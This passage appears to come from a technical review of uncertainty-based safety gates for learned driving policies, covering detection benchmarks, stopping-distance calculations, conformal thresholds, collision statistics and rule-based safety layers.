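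The test included only changes that made the agent fail, so it cannot measure how often an ensemble raises an alarm in unfamiliar but harmless situations, such as the broken-down car in the far lane.

### Benchmarks built around learned dynamics

Many later detectors monitor the agent's surroundings rather than its values. They use a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that something has changed. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built such detectors from ensembles of five models and tested them on seven control tasks with eight kinds of anomaly, including faulty sensors, simulated wind and altered gravity.

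Danesh and Fern chose anomalies in almost the opposite way to Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro. They avoided changes that make the agent fail soon afterwards, because a crash is trivial to detect and leaves no time to act. On the cart-pole task, for example, their anomalies lowered the average return only from 500 to between 405 and 448. Such anomalies are a better test for a driving gate, which must warn before a collision. Danesh and Fern report that their detectors did better than chance but left significant room for improvement.

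Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier benchmarks mostly used anomalies with no pattern over time. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, causes similar errors in one reading after another. To imitate this, they trained agents with random noise that was independent at every step, then made it correlated:

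$$Y_t = 0.95\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Y_t is the error at step t, and ε_t is a new random amount. If a position reading is wrong by 2 metres at one step, it will be wrong by about 1.9 metres at the next.

The leading detector at the time, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), mostly failed to detect the change. Its average AUC was 0.51 when the agent received only the noise, 0.59 when the noise distorted the agent's observations, and 0.57 when it altered the environment itself. A model that predicts one step ahead predicts another distorted position from a distorted one, so its error stays small. The detector also evaluates each step separately, without accounting for how the errors accumulate.

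Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, computes statistics such as peaks and correlations over the last ten steps. It had the highest AUC in 30 of the 32 settings with correlated noise. But on older tests with severe, sudden anomalies, PEDM was usually much better. For example, when the cart's actions were severely disturbed, PEDM had an AUC of 0.98 and DEXTER had 0.55.

This study did not test an ensemble of value networks, so its results do not show that disagreement between Q-values fails on correlated errors. There is still reason to expect difficulty, because an ensemble that receives only the current state cannot distinguish a new position error from one that has lasted ten seconds. If every distorted state looks ordinary by itself, there is no reason for the members' Q-values to disagree.

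Nasvytis and colleagues use a remedy, the *cumulative sum*, that could also work for a driving gate. It adds up how far each score lies above its usual average and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Suppose c_v is normally 0.010 and rises to 0.015 for as long as a sensor is faulty. A threshold of 0.02 on c_v would never raise an alarm, but a limit of 0.03 on the cumulative sum would raise one at the seventh decision. The agent decides once a second on the highway, so the alarm would come seven seconds after the fault began. The method suits slow faults better than a stopped vehicle ahead.

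### Eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly

The most recent of these benchmarks, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026), shows how much the choice of metric matters. It uses one DQN agent trained on LunarLander and introduces an anomaly after 166 of 500 steps. The nine kinds of anomaly include noisy, missing and delayed readings, a stuck engine control and altered physics. The table averages the results over all nine.

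| What the detector measures | AUC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of predicted next state (PEDM) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of familiar data nearby | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement about the next state | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Distance from the familiar average | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
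| Divergence from similar trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative deviation | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The ensemble in this table consists of dynamics models, so its members disagree about the next state, not the return. Its middling rank therefore doesn't show how well value ensembles would do, because their members could agree about the next second and disagree about a collision ten seconds later, or the reverse.

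PEDM was the most reliable at ranking anomalous steps above normal ones, but the slowest to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score in a set of familiar data, and most anomalies stayed below that until late in the episode or never reached it. The maximum possible delay was 334 steps. Lowering the threshold enough to detect 95% of anomalous steps would have triggered an alarm on 38% of normal steps.

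Averages also hide large differences between types of anomaly. For sensor noise, missing readings, shuffled readings and a sudden shift in all readings, the best detector had an AUC of at least 0.997. The best AUC was 0.697 for delayed readings and 0.636 for physics that changed only when the main engine fired. Worn brakes are a comparable problem in a car, because the car behaves normally until the agent brakes.

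Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of computing AUC, which compares the steps after an anomaly with the steps before it. In runs without any anomaly, this comparison gave an AUC of 0.81 for the trajectory-divergence detector and about 0.67 for the disagreement between dynamics models, because the last part of a landing differs from the first. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each anomalous step with the same step of a normal run. Danesh and Fern, like Nasvytis and colleagues, compared steps before and after the change, so their figures may partly reflect this effect. The start of a drive towards an intersection also differs from its end, so a test of a driving gate would need the same precaution.

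The benchmark covers one game and one trained agent, with 20 anomalous runs for each kind of anomaly. Its ranking may not hold in traffic, where many other vehicles move independently.

### Predicting failures in simulated traffic

The largest driving test measured whether uncertainty predicts failure, not whether it detects unfamiliar situations. Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 simulated drives on held-out Waymo maps into tenths by their trained policy's uncertainty. The share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road or short of the goal rose with each tenth, from 1.01% in the least uncertain to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

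This is a strong relationship, but a gate based on it would make many errors. About 85% of the drives in the most uncertain tenth succeeded. The failure rates in the paper's main results add up to 3.6%. If the drives in this analysis failed at the same overall rate, the most uncertain tenth contains about 42% of all failures, so a gate that stopped only those drives would miss more than half. The published result also does not show how long before a failure the uncertainty rose, so the gate might stop some drives too late to prevent failure.

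Marvi and colleagues also converted the score into a probability of failure, which differed from the observed rate by 1.4 percentage points on average. A forecast of 3.6% for every drive would do at least as well on this measure without distinguishing any drive from another, so the rise from 1.01% to 14.96% is more informative.

The policy estimated its uncertainty by running the network five times with dropout and adding the spread of the value estimates to a measure of how much the proposed actions differed. The result therefore supports the idea that uncertainty about values and actions identifies difficult traffic, but the failure rates do not apply to an ensemble. An ensemble might do better, as in the tests by Sedlmeier and colleagues. It would also avoid a drawback of dropout, which lowered the standard policy's success rate on Waymo scenes from 99.3% to 98.5%.

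The figures also do not carry over to unfamiliar traffic, because the test maps, though new to the policy, came from the same dataset as its training maps. Marvi and colleagues do not report the same breakdown for Argoverse 2, where the policy succeeded much less often. That breakdown would show whether the uncertainty rises along with the failures when the traffic changes.

### Why the members can agree in an unfamiliar situation

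Sometimes the state does not include the new feature, such as ice on the road for the highway agent. In the original LunarLander, the pad is always in the same place and its position is not part of the state, so Sedlmeier and colleagues had to add it before they could test whether the ensemble detected a moved pad. Without it, the spacecraft's initial state would have been the same wherever the pad was.

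Even when the information reaches the networks, they can lose it by mapping a new state onto the features of an old one. Autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress and reconstruct familiar inputs, have a related weakness. Mittag and colleagues warn that an autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs just as accurately, so its error stays low and it raises no alarm.

A third cause is a bias that all the members share. They learn from the same simulator, and different random samples of its data cannot correct a mistake that every sample contains. Suppose that crossing cars in the simulator always hold their speed, while some real drivers accelerate when they see a truck pulling out. A car 60 metres away at 12 m/s looks the same in the simulator and on the road. Every member has trained on thousands of examples in which the truck can cross in time, so they all agree that it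 can, and they are all wrong when the driver accelerates. More members or stronger priors would not help, because the state is familiar.

Perception errors can also keep disagreement low in an unfamiliar situation. If the perception software mistakes a lorry across the road for an overhead sign and removes it from the list of obstacles, the agent receives a description of an empty road, one of the states most familiar from training. Delayed readings are equally misleading because they describe a real, ordinary situation that is no longer current. An attacker who manipulates the inputs can exploit this too, by keeping every altered state within the familiar range.

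### What other detectors would catch

The detectors differ in what they can tell a gate before the vehicle acts. The table describes their basic forms.

| Detector | Works before the action | Scores each action separately | Considers later consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| State density | Yes | No | No |
| Prediction error | No | No | No |
| Disagreement between dynamics models | Yes | Yes | Only the next step |
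| Disagreement between value networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A density detector estimates how much familiar data lies close to the current state. It does not depend on features learned for driving, so it can detect differences that do not affect the value networks' outputs. But its estimate gets worse as the number of inputs grows, and the positions and speeds of 25 cars make up many inputs. It also cannot distinguish the risk of braking from that of changing lanes, because both actions start from the same state.

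Prediction error can reveal changes that leave the state looking ordinary. Suppose a truck at 20 m/s brakes at what should be 4 m/s², but the road is wet and it slows by only 2 m/s². After one second, a dynamics model predicts a speed of 16 m/s, but the measured speed is 18 m/s, a clear error of 2 m/s. The input to a value ensemble is just a truck doing 18 m/s behind another vehicle, which is not unusual. However, prediction error can be calculated only after the outcome is known, so it can reveal the braking problem only after the truck has braked, and it cannot be used to reject a lane change before it begins.

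Disagreement between value networks can do that, and it can also respond to missing experience several steps ahead, which raised the scores in the grid with coloured doors. The detectors' strengths differ enough to justify using more than one, for example a value ensemble to screen actions and a dynamics model to check their results. Nasvytis and colleagues likewise suggest combining DEXTER with PEDM. However, two detectors that each raise a false alarm in 1% of decisions can together raise one in up to 2%.

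None of these benchmarks measures how much a value ensemble would add to such a combination. Sedlmeier and colleagues and Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro compared ensembles only with forms of dropout, and the later benchmarks compared other detectors with each other. The framework published by Mittag and colleagues accepts new detectors and environments, so researchers could use it to compare a value ensemble with density and prediction error on the same drives, leaving some kinds of traffic out of the training.

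## What the approach guarantees and what it leaves unproved

The driving studies do not claim to prove that an agent with an uncertainty gate is safe. In 2021, Hoel and colleagues called it an open question whether anyone can formally guarantee safety with a learning-based method. There are proofs of narrower claims. Some put a limit on how often the gate fires in familiar traffic, and others compare the vehicle's driving with that of its fallback, but all of them rest on assumptions that may not hold in unfamiliar traffic.

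### Crashes with and without an alarm

A vehicle with a gate can crash in a drive in which the gate never fired, or in one in which it did:

$$P(\text{collision}) = P(\text{collision, no alarm}) + P(\text{collision, alarm})$$

Suppose an agent without a gate would crash in 20 of 1,000 drives. With the gate on, 5 of those drives still end in a crash because the gate raises no alarm. In 3 others, the alarm comes too late for the fallback to help. The gate also raises an alarm in 50 drives that would have ended safely, and in one of them the vehicle brakes so hard that another car hits it from behind. Crashes fall from 20 to 9, although the gate detects 15 of the 20 dangerous drives.

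Safety depends on detecting the danger early enough and having a fallback that is safe to start from the vehicle's current state. A detection benchmark can measure how often and how quickly a score responds, but not whether the vehicle still has room to stop.

Engineers can use drives with the gate off to estimate how many crashes would occur without a prior alarm. The gate doesn't affect the driving until it first fires, so they only have to count the crashes in which the score never passed the threshold. They can try any number of thresholds on the same recordings. To estimate crashes after an alarm, they need new drives with the gate on, because the fallback changes what happens next. None of the three studies by Hoel and colleagues reports the two kinds of crash separately.

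### Room to stop

For a stationary obstacle, the distance at which the alarm must come is easy to calculate. If the vehicle travels at speed v, makes a decision every Δt seconds and brakes at a constant rate a, it needs at most

$$d = v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In the highway test of Hoel and colleagues, the fallback needs 78 metres to stop the truck from 25 m/s, braking at 4 m/s². If the obstacle comes into range just after a decision, the truck travels up to 25 metres more before the next decision, for a total of 103 metres. The table includes this full one-second wait.

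| Braking | Distance needed | Detection at 200 m | Detection at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 103 m | Stops with 97 m to spare | Hits at 10 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 181 m | Stops with 19 m to spare | Hits at 19 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 338 m | Hits at 17 m/s | Hits at 22 m/s |

Detection at 200 metres, the limit of the truck's sensors, leaves ample room for the actual fallback. At 90 metres, the outcome depends on when the agent makes its next decision. If it decides immediately, the truck stops 12 metres short of the obstacle, but if it has just made a decision, the truck hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² would need 313 metres even without the wait for a decision. That is farther than the truck's sensors can reach, so no detector could prevent the crash.

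This calculation holds whatever the networks have learned, provided that the alarm comes in time, the brakes reach full strength at once and nobody is following too closely. A brake delay of half a second would add 12.5 metres to the stopping distance. On a slippery road the truck might decelerate at only 2 m/s², which would use up most of the margin.

### A provable limit on false alarms

*Conformal calibration* is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It makes no assumptions about how the networks work. For a driving gate, the procedure could run as follows:

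1. Let the finished agent complete 99 new drives in familiar traffic with the gate off.
2. Note the highest uncertainty score in each drive.
3. Sort these 99 maxima and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

The next drive in the same kind of traffic then has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If all 100 drives, including the new one, come from the same random process, the new drive's maximum is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which is five of the 100 ranks. For n earlier drives and a permitted alarm rate α, the threshold is the maximum with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

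The limit on the share of drives with at least one alarm holds even when successive decisions within a drive resemble each other, because the method treats each drive as one unit. It also holds once the gate is on, because the gate changes nothing before its first alarm. It does not restrict how many more alarms follow in the same drive.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 drives that engineers might have recorded. For one particular set, the true rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a rate of 3% or 8% would not be surprising. With 999 drives, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Stricter limits need more data. A guarantee of 1% requires at least 99 drives, and a guarantee of 0.1% requires at least 999. With only the minimum number of drives, the threshold is the highest recorded score.

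The guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes. A threshold set using simulated drives has no guaranteed alarm rate on real roads, and the same is true of a threshold set using summer traffic and applied in winter.

The same reasoning can limit misses, but only for dangers that engineers already know how to produce. They could simulate 99 drives that end in a particular kind of crash and record the highest score in each drive before the last moment when the fallback could have prevented the crash. If they set the threshold at the fifth-smallest of these maxima, the gate would miss a new crash of the same kind with a probability of at most 5%. As with Zhang's calibration for an electricity grid, this limit does not cover unfamiliar kinds of failure.

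### Why misses have no general limit

No detector can guarantee a detection rate for every novelty. Suppose a gate fires in at most 5% of familiar drives. Now suppose the truck carries a much heavier load than in training, so it brakes only half as hard, and nothing in the state describes the load. As the truck approaches the intersection at constant speed, the agent receives the same states, with the same frequency, as in training. The gate therefore fires in at most 5% of these approaches too, although starting to brake at the usual point would now be dangerous.

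Even if most novelties change the inputs, a useful detector has to accept some inputs it has never received before. Almost every ordinary state is new in its exact numbers, and the vehicle could never drive if the detector flagged them all. Suppose the detector accepts three cars with gaps of 21, 34 and 48 metres because it has data on similar patterns. Unfamiliar traffic could consist entirely of such accepted patterns, arranged so that the agent's usual action leads to a crash. A critic could in principle construct traffic of this kind for any detector that accepts some unseen states.

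A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how unfamiliar traffic differs from familiar traffic. For a range check, the assumption is that every dangerous novelty takes some input outside its training range. An ensemble needs every dangerous novelty to change the networks' features enough to make the members disagree. Engineers can test this for the novelties they think of, but detection benchmarks give different results for different kinds of anomaly, which is a reason not to extend the result to untested novelties.

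### What a test without collisions shows

If each drive has probability p of a collision, the probability of completing n independent drives without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Completing n drives without a collision therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 3/n.

| Drives without a collision | 95% upper limit on the collision rate |
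|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

At the 2020 intersection, the gate removed all collisions from 100 test drives in familiar traffic, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%. Even this limit is somewhat optimistic. Hoel and colleagues evaluated the agent on the same 100 drives after every 50,000 training steps, so the 60 evaluations over three million steps cover only 100 starting situations. They also based the threshold on the scores in these drives and then tested the gate on them. They did not choose the threshold to prevent particular collisions, so the effect may be small, but measuring it would require new drives.

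In 2021, Hoel and colleagues reported no collisions when agents from five training runs each drove 1,000 test episodes with both uncertainty limits on. All five agents drove the same episodes, so a dangerous situation missing from one agent's test was missing from all of them. The upper limit on each agent's collision rate therefore remains about 0.3%, not the 0.06% that 5,000 different episodes would give. Strictly, the 3/n rule also requires the settings to be chosen before the test, but the study tried several combinations of uncertainty limits on these episodes. Running the chosen combination on 1,000 new episodes would remove this problem.

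A limit of 0.3% per crossing is far too high for a real vehicle. A truck that crossed 100 such intersections a day at that rate would have a collision about every three days. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million drives without a collision. At 48.9 seconds each, that is more than four and a half years of simulated driving. Many computers in parallel could finish these drives quickly, but the result would apply only to traffic like the simulator's.

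### Using the learned policy only where it beats the fallback

A gate with a fixed threshold does not check whether the fallback would do any better than the action it replaces. Several studies explicitly compare the two. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a conventional rule-based policy by default and switches to the learned policy only when the rule-based one seems to be in difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either policy alone.

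Cao and colleagues derive that confidence from the training data with the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, the standard form of the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the average of many independent samples approximately follows a normal distribution. A typical lower bound on a policy's expected return, with 95% confidence, is

$$L = \bar{R} - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where R̄ is the average of n recorded returns and s is their standard deviation. Suppose the fallback has an expected return of 0.8, and the learned policy has averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 9 drives the lower bound is 0.74, so the fallback keeps control. After 100 drives it is 0.85, and the learned policy takes over.

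Such a bound requires independent samples from situations like the present one, and enough of them for the normal approximation to work. It is least reliable when crashes are rare. If 50 recorded drives all succeeded with a return of 1, the standard deviation of the returns is zero and the lower bound is also 1, but by the 3/n rule the true crash rate could be as high as 6%.

The method has also run on a real car, whereas the studies by Hoel and colleagues were purely simulated. Cao, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) designed a version in which more training should never make the driving worse, described in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. They report that it matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.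 A demonstration shows that the switching works in practice, but measuring a low crash rate takes far more driving.

#### A vote among value networks

The version closest to the ensemble gate comes from Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained ten value networks, each on its own random sample of the experience, but without prior networks. The vehicle uses the learned action only under these conditions:

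- The networks' average value for the learned action is at least as high as for the fallback's action.
- The share of networks that rate the learned action higher exceeds a threshold.
- Both actions have had a minimum number of training updates in similar states.

Otherwise, a conventional planner takes over. It generates seven possible trajectories, predicts where the other vehicles will be, and picks the best one with no predicted collision. If there is none, it brakes.

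The vote can accept actions that a limit on variance would reject. Suppose three networks value the learned action at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the planner's action at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. Their estimates of how well the drive will go differ, but all three rate the learned action 0.2 higher. If the situation is difficult for both policies, switching to the planner would not help. In unfamiliar traffic, however, all three networks could be wrong about which action is better.

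Zhou and colleagues say the combined system is guaranteed to outperform the planner. Their training method gives this some theoretical support, because the networks learn the value of taking an action once and then following the planner. By the policy improvement theorem, a vehicle that always takes an action whose value is at least that of the planner's action will do at least as well as the planner overall.

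But the theorem requires exact values. If each chosen action is really worse than the planner's by up to ε, the total loss can reach

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Zhou and colleagues used γ = 0.995, so the loss can be 200 times the error in a single decision. An error of 0.001 per decision could add up to a loss of 0.2, on a scale where a successful drive is worth 1. They did not derive a limit on these errors from the vote, and they set the thresholds by hand.

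The guarantee also does not specifically limit collisions, because the reward was 1 for completing the turn and 0 for either a collision or getting stuck. If the planner never crashed but got stuck in 30% of drives, a learned policy that never got stuck but crashed in 20% would count as better, because it would complete more turns. A designer who wants to limit collisions would have to penalise them separately.

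In simulated left turns at a junction without traffic lights, the learned policy alone did worse than the planner for about the first 120,000 training steps, but the combined system never did worse than the planner. Its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% as training continued, with 1,000 attempts in each test. This is good evidence that the comparison protects a vehicle from a poorly trained policy. The remaining 5.2% of drives ended in a collision or got stuck, and the paper does not give separate figures for the two. The tests also used the same kind of traffic as the training, so they do not show that the comparison works in unfamiliar traffic.

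The minimum number of training updates matters because variance alone would make it hard to tell a state the agent had never met from one it had met a few times. In three example states, the variance of the networks' values was 0.005 after 431 updates, 0.013 after 38 and 0.017 after none. In one drive, the agent reached a state with no training data, and the variance rose from 0.007 to 0.028 in 0.2 seconds. The update count and the variance both gave a warning, and the planner then braked for a turning car that the learned action might have hit.

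The count is not a complete safeguard either. To decide which states are similar, Zhou and colleagues divided the range of each input into ten steps. With four numbers for each of three vehicles (the automated car and two others), this gives 10¹² combinations, compared with about 300,000 recorded frames. Counting is practical only because the traffic at one junction occupies a small part of that space. The count also records training updates, so a single experience used 50 times adds 50 to it, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

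#### When the fallback is also learned

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) applies a similar comparison to two learned policies. One imitates human demonstrations, and the other starts from the first and improves through reinforcement learning. The vehicle follows the second policy only if the estimated probability that it is better than the first exceeds 1 − δ, for example 95% if δ is 0.05. The paper uses this rule to derive a lower bound on the combined policy's return.

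The probability comes from a learned distribution of returns, so the limit may not hold if that distribution is wrong. The fallback policy, which imitates people, has also learned from a limited set of situations and may therefore act badly in unfamiliar traffic, in which case a guarantee of doing no worse is worth little.

### An independent safety layer

Hoel and colleagues say in all three of their driving studies that a real vehicle will probably need an underlying safety layer. Such a layer checks each action against explicit rules and replaces any action that breaks them, regardless of the networks' estimates.

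A simple rule would be for the truck to keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Suppose both vehicles travel at 25 m/s. The vehicle ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², so it needs at least 39 metres to stop. The truck brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of one second and needs 103 metres. A gap of 64 metres would therefore prevent a collision, whatever the agent has learned. But if the vehicle ahead hits an obstacle and stops instantly, the truck needs a gap of the full 103 metres, and if a wet road halves the truck's braking, even that isn't enough.

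The same rule requires 103 metres for a vehicle that is already stationary, so it would have stopped the truck in the highway test without any estimate of uncertainty. Hoel and colleagues argue that the gate could reduce how often a safety layer intervenes. That would be useful because an earlier response can be gentler, but they did not build a safety layer or measure the reduction.

Other studies suggest that explicit rules can be effective. In the highway simulations of *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), a learned policy had collision rates of 2% to 4% without added safety rules and 0% with them, at almost the same speed. As with the gate, how much evidence the 0% rate provides depends on the number of drives.

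More formal safety layers depend on a model of the traffic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) uses a model checker, a program that tests a mathematical model against a safety requirement, to give the agent a set of safe actions to choose from. The study's rule-based comparison policy never causes a collision if its observations are perfect, but no real sensor provides perfect observations.

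Xiao Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, built a layer for highway driving that guarantees what the paper calls legal safety by making the vehicle follow traffic rules. This is a narrower aim than preventing every collision, because other drivers may break the rules. If the vehicle leaves the safe range, the layer relaxes its constraints and brings the vehicle back as soon as possible. *面向可信自动驾驶决策* (roughly, "Towards trustworthy decisions in autonomous driving") trains the agent against worst-case disturbances and masks unsafe actions using an interpretable model of driving knowledge. Its claim of collision safety can be no more reliable than that model.

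All these layers need accurate perception of the surroundings, and they usually share their sensors with the agent. Suppose the gate misses 10% of dangerous situations and the safety layer misses 1%. If their failures were independent, both would miss only 0.1% of dangerous situations. But if a perception error hides the obstacle from both in 0.5% of dangerous situations, both miss at least 0.5%, however good the rules and the ensemble are. A separate sensor that can trigger braking by itself would address this problem better than more ensemble members.

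### Uncertainty scores as safety evidence

Safety standards for road vehicles also address situations that the developers did not foresee. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component failure, as when the truck braked too late for a stopped vehicle although its simulated sensors and brakes worked as designed. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Its aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

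Hoel and colleagues proposed collecting situations with high uncertainty scores to improve training. This could also help developers find unknown scenarios. If they tracked how often alarms reveal something new, a falling rate would suggest that fewer such scenarios remain, but only among those that make the ensemble disagree. Long periods without an alarm are weak evidence that few remain, because the gate also raises no alarm when it misses a hazard.

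To present the gate itself as a safety measure, a developer would have to show, in addition to a low false-alarm rate, the miss rates for several kinds of traffic left out of the training, the time remaining after each alarm, and how well the fallback worked from the states in which the alarms occurred. The developer would have to repeat these tests after every retraining.

Regulation also affects the choice of fallback. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows a system to ask the driver to take over and requires a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, if the driver does not respond. An ensemble alarm could be one reason for such a request, but the request alone would not be enough for a sudden obstacle. If a driver takes ten seconds to respond, a truck at 25 m/s covers 250 metres, more than the sensor range in the highway study, so the vehicle has to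 start braking without waiting for the driver.
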